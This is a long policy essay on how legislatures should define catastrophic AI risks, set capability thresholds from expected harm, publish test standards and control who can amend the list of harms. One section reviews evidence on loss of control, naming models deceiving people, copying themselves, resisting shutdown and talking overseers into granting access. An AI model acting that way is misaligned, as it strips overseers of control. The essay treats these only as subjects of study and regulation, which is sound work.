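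Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on speech if the law is clear, the aim is legitimate and the measure is necessary in a democratic society. This leaves more room for laws against hate speech than American law does, but the European Court of Human Rights still protects political speech strongly. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), it ruled for a man convicted after distributing a forged newspaper that reported a presidential candidate's death. It held that Article 10 does not forbid people to share information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the court said that states should not remain passive when they have evidence of a threat to their elections, but found that Britain had done enough about alleged Russian interference.

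### Four ways to draft the category

The examples in this table are illustrative, and the legal assessments are predictions because no court has ruled on a persuasion threshold for AI models.

| Option | What it would cover | US First Amendment | European human rights law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave persuasion out | Only persuasion that helps cause a listed harm | Raises no new speech problem | Allowed, if other laws protect elections |
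| Covert or coercive techniques only | Blackmail, subliminal messages, chatbots posing as real people | Safe for blackmail and fraud; doubtful for all hidden persuasion | Probably allowed if the techniques are precisely defined |
| Conduct but not viewpoint | Networks of fake accounts, impersonating election officials, false voting dates | Strongest against fraud and lies about how to vote | Probably allowed if proportionate and neutral between parties |
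| Reporting duties only | Publishing tests of persuasive ability | Uncertain if reports must cover disputed political categories | Probably allowed if the duty is limited |

The EU AI Act prohibits subliminal and purposefully manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. An American rule against covert techniques would have to forbid deception about something specific, such as a chatbot's claim to be a voter's neighbour, because the Supreme Court held in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that people may distribute political leaflets anonymously. "Coercive" should refer only to threats. If it also covered appeals to fear or guilt, which DeepMind's list of manipulative techniques includes, a regulator could apply it to almost any campaign.

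A conduct rule avoids most of these difficulties because it depends on what someone does with a model. A person who sends voters the wrong polling date breaks the rule whichever party benefits. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which applied to every cause. A conduct rule is weak as a capability threshold because nobody can observe the conduct before the model's release. Such rules fit better in election and fraud law, where they can also apply to people who spread the same lies without AI.

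Requiring developers to report how persuasive their models are on topics such as immigration or abortion would provide much-needed evidence, but the requirement could be challenged under the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Reports on political persuasion would also give officials material for pressuring developers informally, as earlier US administrations did with social media companies. A safer requirement would cover fraud and social engineering, and let developers decide whether to publish political results.

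Leaving persuasion off the catastrophic list is the best option on present evidence. Testers could still measure social engineering where it helps a model carry out a cyberattack or obtain a pathogen, because the law already lists those harms. The list would not cover a campaign that slowly undermined trust in elections without fraud or hacking. This gap matters, but a catastrophic-risk regulator could act against such a campaign only by deciding which political arguments were illegitimate.

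Even a statute that omits persuasion needs an explicit speech exclusion, because officials could use a power over weapons or cyberattacks to pressure developers over their models' political answers. The statute could bar officials from using a safety power to require, reward or punish a change in the lawful opinions or political information that a model expresses. It should also specify that technical help with a listed harm is not protected merely because it comes with an opinion. The ban should apply to informal requests as well as orders, and to safety powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June 2026.

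## Turning a harm into a capability test

Once legislators have listed a harm, somebody has to decide which test result will trigger a duty. If the statute leaves that entirely to an agency, officials can tighten or loosen the law by changing a test that few outsiders will read. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method that starts from expected harm. Legislators can write a similar procedure into the law, requiring the agency to describe the attack, find the step at which most attackers fail, choose a task that tests that step, and measure the model's uplift on it. The agency would then set the result at which the duty begins, with a margin for error.

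### A worked example with invented figures

Anterola and colleagues calculate yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. The extra harm from a model is the yearly harm with the model minus the yearly harm without it.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that small groups with little training make 20 attempts a year to release a known pathogen in a city, and that each success would kill 10,000 people. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success, so an attack would succeed about once every fifty years, and the expected toll would be 20 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 200 deaths a year. If the model raises the chance to 1 percent, an attack would succeed about once every five years, and the expected toll would rise to 2,000 deaths a year.

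An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so its overall chance is the product of the chances at each step.

| Step (invented figures) | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the agent | 50% | 50% |
| Produce it in a laboratory | 2% | 20% |
| Prepare it for use | 50% | 50% |
| Release it | 20% | 20% |
| Whole attempt | 0.1% | 1% |

The whole tenfold increase comes from the laboratory step, where most groups fail. Even perfect help with obtaining the agent could at most double the total, because groups already obtain it half the time. The test should therefore measure laboratory production rather than general knowledge of biology. Real attackers may have several ways to complete a step and need only one to work, so treating each step as a single route understates the danger.

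The regulator next decides how much extra risk to accept. If it accepts 100 extra expected deaths a year, it can allow the chance of success to rise from 0.1 to 0.15 percent, so the chance at the laboratory step can rise from 2 to 3 percent. Testers could measure the rise at that step by asking beginners to grow a harmless organism, half of them with the model and half without. By a standard calculation, they would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 2 to 3 percent reliably, so an affordable trial would usually miss it. They would need only about 50 in each group to detect a rise from 2 to 20 percent.

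The rule therefore needs a margin for error. The duty could, for example, start when nobody can rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened safeguards for a forthcoming model, Astra, because early tests could not rule out that it had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) likewise argued for larger safety buffers at higher levels of risk. But a margin without limits would make the rule easy to expand, because a danger that can't be measured can never be ruled out. The statute should state how large the margin is and apply it only to the results of a specified test.

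The trial measures only the chance of success. The other two numbers come from intelligence reports and expert guesses, yet they affect the pass mark just as much. If officials decided that groups make 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the same limit of 100 extra deaths would let the chance of success rise only from 0.1 to 0.105 percent, and almost any useful biology model would raise it more than that. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give people a reason to produce artificially low estimates, but an official who wants more control has a reason to produce high ones. A statute can require the agency to publish all three numbers, with a source and a range for each, so that outsiders notice when one changes.

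Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor for how a company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access online, less for vetted customers, and possibly more if anyone can download the model. If vetting cut the extra risk to 2 percent of its public level, the 1,800 extra deaths in the example would fall to 36, which is within the limit. A bad test result can therefore justify restricting access without justifying a ban. But the factor for vetted customers is a guess until someone measures how often impostors pass the vetting.

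### Choosing the comparison

OpenAI's biology threshold measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. With a fixed baseline, nearly every model will eventually cross the threshold, even if it offers only help that people can already get elsewhere. If testers instead compare each model with the best one already on the market, a series of small improvements could add up to a great danger without any single model crossing the threshold.

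Models that anyone can download complicate the comparison, because restricting one company achieves little if a free model can do the same work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 2025 downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills, and that the gap was narrower in later tests. A sensible statute would compare a model with what was available on a fixed date to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and with what is available now to judge whether restricting one more model would reduce the danger.

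### The same sum for civic discourse

Suppose a legislature borrowed from the EU's Digital Services Act, added "harm to civic discourse" to its list of catastrophic risks, and asked an agency to derive a test for it.

| Term | Biological attack | Harm to civic discourse |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Attacks that someone begins; police and intelligence records give a rough count | Could mean posts, campaigns or broadcasts; no agreed count |
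| Chance of success | Share of attempts that complete every step; trials can measure some steps | No agreed point at which discourse has been harmed |
| Harm per success | Deaths, estimated from past outbreaks and disease models | No unit |

The evidence in the biology column is also weak. Anterola and colleagues think it is too thin to support a numerical threshold for biological weapons, and they do not estimate attempts or deaths. But if experts disagree about whether there are 2 attempts a year or 20, that is a factual dispute, and new evidence could prove one of them wrong. Before an agency could write a test for damage to public debate, it would have to settle a political dispute about whether an angry campaign damaged that debate or improved it.

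The sum does work for some harms to elections. If someone sends voters a false polling date, the act and the loss are both specific, so investigators can count the messages, estimate how many recipients missed the vote and express the harm in lost votes. Drafters can use the sum to screen proposed additions to the list, and should leave off any harm that has no unit of measurement. If a harm has a unit but no reliable probability, it can still support lighter duties, such as testing and reporting, while researchers look for better evidence.

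### What the cyber tests measure

Cyber skills are the easiest of the listed risks to test, because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks, known as cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

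AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and nobody planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold.

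The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. These limits matter for predicting real attacks, but the results still show that the models can find their own way through a hardened network. A capability threshold should measure what a model can do without its safeguards, because the result is meant to determine how strong those safeguards must be.

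Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. If a statute had named it as the official test, regulators would have been left with a test that could no longer show which of the two Astra models was more dangerous.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on which test an agency chooses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of the firm's easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but solved none of the "Elite" ones. The duty would have applied to GPT-6 Astra if an agency had set its threshold at solving Zero Energy, but not if it had required success on an Elite challenge. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since the model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

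Anterola and colleagues propose requiring extra precautions once a model can complete The Last Ones from start to finish. They would fix the number of attempts in advance and set the computing budget at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), because models do better with a larger budget. The precautions would begin when the bottom of the confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fits the results, is above zero. This is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the outcome. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which gives a range of roughly 3 to 56 percent.

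With the formula they use, however, the bottom of the range is above zero after a single success, so the rule gives no protection against a lucky run. Requiring the bottom of the range to be at least 5 percent would give some protection. GPT-5.5 would then fall short, while Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in a later evaluation, would qualify because its range starts at about 26 percent. Failures are just as easy to overinterpret, since a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31 percent.

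Cyber range tests give only an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, so a regulator still needs figures for attempts and damage. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. They chose many of the inputs themselves and left out the benefits to defenders. About 73 percent of the total comes from phishing and other common attacks, none of which would individually come close to a catastrophe. If an agency used that total to justify a threshold for catastrophic risk, it would be counting ordinary fraud toward it. The agency should count only incidents large enough to meet the statute's definition.

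### What the biology trial found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

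Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). When the researchers combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The AI group did get further on average, and more of its members completed the stage at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

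The trial is useful evidence against large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out that they gave dangerous help. The researchers had expected nearly 19 percent of the internet group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. Developers have since released much stronger models.

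The trial also showed how easily experts can choose the wrong step for a capability threshold. They had expected cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) to be hard for beginners because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Far more people failed at assembling the DNA and at producing the virus.

Written tests are cheaper than trials but can mislead. Models outperform experts on some biology tests, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Anterola and colleagues note that most existing tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge, while the later physical stages of an attack have no agreed tests. A practical scheme would screen every model with written tests and use occasional laboratory trials to check whether the scores still predict what people can do.

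A threshold defined only in words would be worse than either kind of test. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training. In April 2026 the company said it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed that threshold. It also said that "many models already" gave significant help if its higher threshold was read literally, though it had not intended that reading. A company can revise its own policy, but an official enforcing the same words in a statute could choose the literal reading.

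### Why loss of control and automated research lack agreed tests

Biologists know roughly what a terrorist would have to do, but nobody knows the steps by which a model would escape its developer's control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute, such as deceiving people and self-copying. None of the studies gave strong evidence of how models behave outside a test, and the two on self-copying had conflicting results. The review rates the case for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the harm.

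The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, so the danger may have grown since. Better tests may also be impossible to run responsibly, because a researcher cannot release a model into real networks to see whether it will resist being shut down. Uuk and colleagues argue that regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for every risk, or they will neglect those hardest to study. That is a good reason to keep loss of control on the list, and its harm can at least be measured in deaths and damage. But the evidence supports duties to test models and report incidents better than it supports an automatic ban at a particular score.

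Persuasion is one of the eight properties, so an agency with authority over loss of control could start testing how well models change people's political views. The agency would then be expanding its authority by interpretation and bringing back a category that legislators had left out. A drafter can prevent this by limiting persuasion tests to whether a model can talk its overseers into giving it access or leaving it running.

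Automated AI research injures nobody directly, so a test's threshold score can't be derived from a direct harm. Anterola and colleagues suggest measuring the pace of AI progress, estimating the normal trend, and triggering duties when a model breaks it. Outsiders could check this, but the result would depend on the benchmarks used, and a company might break the trend simply by buying more chips.

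### How stand-ins fail

Because direct tests are difficult, legislators often regulate something that is easier to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* collects cases in which the easier measure stopped serving the law's purpose. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers that hostile countries might use to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million operations a second. Ordinary computers soon passed that speed, and the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

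A stand-in for a harm can also extend a law to speech. In 1998 Congress banned any "technology, product, service, device" designed mainly to break copy protection. One of the law's architects said the target was "black boxes", meaning physical piracy gadgets. But pirates used free software, and courts applied the ban to program code and to links to websites that offered it. A frontier AI law that banned distributing any "tool" for a listed harm could similarly expand from models to articles about them.

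*The LLM Mirage* describes how the purpose of American controls on AI chips shifted from reducing threats to bargaining over trade. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that used computing power to decide which chips and models needed control. Within four months a new administration said it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of powerful Nvidia chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. *The LLM Mirage* argues that officials could do this easily because they had never given "weaponization" a testable definition, so they did not have to show that the danger had fallen.

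A government may reasonably weigh security against trade. A precise definition would have made that trade-off visible without forcing the government to keep the controls. But the definition that *The LLM Mirage* proposes covers "physical, digital, or psychological harm" and includes systems that can generate targeted propaganda, so a regulator using it could treat political persuasion as a weapon.

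*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends using fewer stand-ins, stating the law's purpose in its text, regularly reviewing whether the measure still serves that purpose, and updating it quickly when it does not. A purpose clause restrains officials only if it is narrow, such as "to prevent mass-casualty weapons." A broad clause, such as "to protect public safety," would give them a reason to go further. Quick updates are safe only if the agency can change the test but not the harm it measures.

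Test scores are also stand-ins for real performance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that a model can score higher than its ability warrants if its training data contained material similar to the test questions. It also cites research in which a model's refusals were a poor indicator of how dangerous its protein designs were. A score should not trigger a duty until someone has shown that it predicts performance on the real task, or on a harmless version of that task.

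### Publishing the standard and withholding the questions

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls the classified cyber benchmark ordered in June 2026 a firmer basis for reviewing models than the computing-power measure in President Biden's 2023 order. But if the standard is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the benchmark still measures what the June order requires.

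There are good reasons to keep some of the test material secret. A detailed biology task could show an attacker how to get past the hardest step, and a list of working software exploits would be useful to any criminal. Developers could also train a model on published questions, or train it to fail them. Secrecy about the standard itself is much harder to defend, because a developer could not tell what was expected of it, and officials could lower the pass mark for a company they disliked or add questions about immigration.

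An agency can publish the harm, the attack scenario, the step under test, the comparison, the computing budget, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the margin. It would withhold the questions, the laboratory protocols and the software flaws, and write new questions regularly. Publishing the pass mark would let a developer aim for a score just below it, which is another reason for a margin.

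AISI and the biology researchers have shown that testers can publish a great deal about their tests. AISI disclosed the purpose of Zero Energy, the number of runs, the costs and its own set-up error. Hong and colleagues published exact success criteria for each task after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security authorised publication.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that a company relying on expert deliberation should still publish the tests and thresholds it currently uses, which can be cautious and can change as methods improve. The paper is responding to a company it quotes as saying that no fixed set of numbers can capture a dangerous capability, an objection developers sometimes raise. A government agency should also publish its current tests and thresholds. Experts may need to interpret a borderline result, but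 they can do so against a standard set before they saw the result.

Even if the criteria are public, an official could slip an unrelated question into the secret set. To prevent this, outsiders with security clearance could check that every question concerns a listed harm. Before testing begins, the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. If a developer later claimed that officials had changed the test to catch its model, a judge could privately compare the questions with the fingerprint.

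## Controlling who can change the list

A list of catastrophic harms written for the AI models of 2025 may omit a danger that appears in 2028. Tests become outdated even faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute found with its hardest cyber range. Somebody therefore needs the power to update the law, but a procedure for easily adding a new kind of weapon to the list can be used just as easily to add harm to "social cohesion".

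### Who can change what

A legislature can make all changes itself, or let an agency propose changes that take effect only if the legislature approves them. It can also let the agency make rules within criteria set by statute. Where there is no statute, a minister or president can announce a change. Most systems mix these procedures, using different ones for the harms, the companies covered and the tests.

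| | Harms | Developers or models covered | Tests and detailed duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | Legislature | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | Developers choose their own tests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature, with yearly advice from an agency | Legislature, with yearly advice from an agency | Agency may add reporting duties |
| EU AI Act | Parliament and Council | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Commission may add benchmarks, on the same terms |
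| US order of June 2026 | President | Director of the National Security Agency | Agencies, through a classified benchmark |
| British and American AI institutes | Ministers | Developers that volunteer | The institutes |

California's lawmakers gave officials less power with each draft. Amendments to S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Early drafts of S.B. 53 let the attorney general decide by regulation who counted as a large developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version replaced that power with recommendations that only the legislature can adopt.

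California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits the advice that the state's Department of Technology can give on changing definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must report on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The department must aim for definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify, which makes it harder to write a definition that targets a company officials dislike. It must also follow any federal definition that fits the act's purposes, so a change to a federal definition could shape its advice.

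This procedure is slow. A clause that legislators dropped from S.B. 53 would have told the attorney general to report if smaller developers became dangerous, but would have required a new law before the state could cover them. CSIS calls that route potentially much longer than the EU's, "albeit more democratic".

New York gave an agency more freedom. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the department whose former head the NRA sued for pressuring insurers. The text published by the New York State Senate fixes the harms in the statute, but the office may consider additional reporting requirements if it decides they would "facilitate safety and transparency" in line with the law's purpose. From 2028 it must also report annually and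 may recommend updates to any part of the law, including the harms. The reporting power deserves the most attention because the text introduces its examples with "including but not limited to". Limiting new reports to catastrophic risk would stop an official from using them to ask about a model's political answers.

### The Commission's delegated powers

The EU lets its executive change more. The Commission can amend the compute threshold, add benchmarks, revise the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk and designate individual models. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 97* gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, three months to object to an amendment. Either body acting alone can extend that period by three months, block the amendment or revoke the Commission's power to make amendments. If neither acts,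 the amendment takes effect, and the Commission's power renews every five years. Under the EU treaties, Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, so absences make an objection harder to pass.

The Commission cannot amend the definition of systemic risk, but the act contains a useful compromise for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* sets out, the Commission may add a use only in an area the act already lists, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. A similar rule for catastrophic risks could let an agency add a new kind of attack within a listed harm. Such a rule works only if the listed areas are narrow. The definition of systemic risk already includes harm to "the society as a whole", and the Commission can issue guidance on what those words mean, so it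 has little need to amend the definition.

Congress could not copy the European veto because of *INS v. Chadha*, the ruling that also weakened its control over emergencies. In an American version, the agency's proposal could not take effect until Congress enacted it.

The EU's experience also shows that an agency with a quick procedure may not use it. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported in August 2025 that the Commission was preparing to brief governments on plans to update the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a threshold review among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although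 experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon cross the threshold.

The choice matters to developers because raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would have freed most of the models above 10²⁵ from the presumption of systemic risk. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 counted about fifteen models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP and three above that.

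Meanwhile, Parliament and the Council amended the act themselves. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the two bodies adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July, less than eight months later. They had a strong reason to hurry, because many of the act's duties were about to begin. The law also gave the Commission power to amend or supplement two more articles.

### New names and remits by announcement

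No statute fixed what the British or American AI testing institute worked on, so each government could change its institute's subject without a vote. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, not on "bias or freedom of speech". It also gave the institute a new team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse. The announcement therefore moved the institute away from lawful speech and further into ordinary crime.

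On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security. CAISI continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks included looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems and resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task closer to trade policy than to safety testing.

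In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House then told CAISI to study whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's talking points. That autumn CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Along with the results of security tests, CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. This helps anyone choosing a model, but it is also a real case of the reuse route, because CAISI tests for weapons knowledge and now has a method for scoring political answers. A later administration could apply a similar method to American models.

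In both announcements, the government said it was moving away from policing speech, which people who worry about content control might welcome. But later governments could reverse the change just as easily. If a statute named the institutes' subjects, a government would have to ask for a vote before changing them.

### Lists that grew and lists that kept to their subject

Website blacklists, phone-record programmes and decades-old emergencies are well known largely because they expanded. Studying only such cases can mislead a drafter about how often mandates grow and why. Suppose a country has 100 safety mandates, 80 of them vaguely worded. Ten of the 100 grow, including eight of the vague ones. A researcher who examined only those ten would find vague wording in 80 percent of them and might blame it for the growth. But 72 of the 90 mandates that did not grow are also vague. That is the same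 80 percent, so the wording made no difference in this invented example. The political scientist Barbara Geddes described this mistake in a 1990 article, *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*.

Four official lists make a fairer comparison.

| List | Who can change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that justify a federal wiretap, US, 1968 | Congress | Grew from 26 crimes to about 95 by 1996, with more since |
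| Select agents (dangerous germs and toxins), US, 1997 | Health and agriculture departments | Roughly doubled to 82 by 2009, then fell to between 60 and 70 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention schedules, in force 1997 | Member states | One round of additions, in force from 2020 |
| Seveso directive on industrial accidents, EU, 1982 | EU legislature | Five main revisions by 2012, all on the same subject |

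Congress allowed wiretaps in 1968 mainly to fight organised crime, and it listed the crimes they could be used for to keep the power narrow. The list later grew from 26 crimes to 95, according to a count that civil liberties groups often cite. Congress added wire fraud, obscenity and, in 2006, price-fixing. It made each addition openly, and a judge still has to approve every wiretap. But even though no agency could change the list, it no longer reflected much of the law's original purpose.

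The agencies that control the select agents list have cut it back. Laboratories that hold a listed germ must register, and staff with access to it must pass a security check. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the programme to animal and plant diseases, which explains much of the list's early growth. Congress also told the two departments that run the programme to review the list every two years and to consider how badly a germ harms people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments exist. In 2012 the departments removed many entries and put the most dangerous remaining ones in a separate tier with stricter security. The law lets the health department consider any other criteria it thinks appropriate, so its wording alone did not keep the list limited to dangerous germs.

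The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list the chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. Member states first changed them in November 2019, after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The additions took effect in June 2020. A Russian chemist had described these agents publicly in the 1990s, so the schedules omitted a known weapon for more than two decades. But the convention bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the schedules list it, so the Salisbury attack was already illegal.

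The Seveso directive is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. A site that holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance must take precautions, and stricter duties apply above a second, higher limit. For chlorine, the limits are 10 and 25 tonnes. Legislators revised the directive after accidents at Bhopal, Basel, Toulouse and elsewhere. In 1996 they replaced most of a list of about 180 named chemicals with general classes of hazard. The revisions widened the rules in places, but the directive still dealt with major accidents.

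The procedure does not explain these differences, since Congress let one list grow while two government departments cut another. A better explanation is who bears the burden of an addition. When regulators add a germ or a chemical, laboratories and manufacturers have to pay for security or inspections, and they complain. When Congress adds a crime to the wiretap list, it pleases prosecutors and looks tough on crime, and future suspects have no lobby to object. Experts can also measure how toxic a chemical is and argue for removing it if the evidence changes, but no measurement could show that price-fixing does not belong on a list of crimes.

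An AI list would combine both situations. Developers have the money and the motive to resist an unnecessary test for weapons knowledge. They have less reason to resist a rule about political answers if a new filter is cheap, and the users who receive the altered answers may never notice. A drafter should therefore expect weapons entries to behave like the chemical schedules and speech entries to behave like the wiretap list. But four lists are too few to show how often mandates grow, and three of these were likely to be stable because they cover physical substances. Finding the true rate would require following a random sample of safety mandates for decades.

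### What sunset clauses have achieved

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which is meant to stop inaction from keeping the power in place. Richard Kearney's *Sunset* (1990), a survey of the American states' experience, found that 36 states passed laws between 1976 and 1981 that would close agencies unless legislators renewed them. About a third of those states later repealed or suspended their laws, often because the reviews took so much time and money. Texas kept its system and has used it to abolish or merge dozens of agencies. A commission with permanent staff examines each agency and publishes recommendations before the deadline.

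Counter-terrorism powers have usually survived their expiry dates. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, and Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it after 2000. In the United States, 16 provisions of the PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

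In *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (2012), Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams criticised expiry periods as long as ten years and said a thorough review was needed before any renewal. In 2005, Australia's parliament had set the power to issue control orders, which restrict a suspect's movements, to expire after ten years. It extended that power in 2014, when the threat from the Islamic State group dominated the debate.

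Some deadlines did lead to real scrutiny. In February 2007 Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against renewing the 2001 powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning. Police had barely used them, and the government had no majority. Parliament restored both in 2013. In 2015 the approaching expiry of Section 215 forced Congress to act on what Edward Snowden had revealed. Section 702's short renewals also brought new limits, although the 2024 renewal widened the power too.

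An expiry date therefore seems to work best when legislators have new information and the government cannot count on winning the vote. A statute can't make the vote uncertain, but it can help inform legislators by requiring an independent report several months before the deadline. The 2006 renewal was disappointing, but it did order the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI, and the audit published in 2007 found extensive misuse of national security letters.

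Sunset clauses can also make a broad power easier to pass. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel found that bills in the US Congress of 2007–08 were more likely to pass if they had a sunset clause. A legislator who doubts a power may accept it for three years, then find that agencies and companies now depend on it. In an AI law, an expiry date suits the power to restrict a model better than the duty to test one. If a deadlocked legislature let the testing duty lapse, the public would lose its best source of evidence about whether it still needed the restrictions.

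### Separating the tests from the harms

On this evidence, a statute should let testers change their methods quickly but leave the list of harms to the legislature. The Seveso directive works this way. The Commission may update its technical annexes, such as those on what a safety report must contain, as long as the updates do not substantially change anyone's obligations. Only the legislature can change the annex listing dangerous substances and their quantities.

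A frontier AI law could let the agency replace test questions, laboratory tasks and simulated networks by publishing a notice. To change a pass mark, the agency would also have to publish a calculation showing that the new mark still corresponds to the level of risk the legislature accepted. The agency could adjust the compute threshold within a range set by the statute. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic would have an agency review the criteria for covered developers every year. Anthropic also expects the covered risks to need adjusting, but does not specify who would adjust them.

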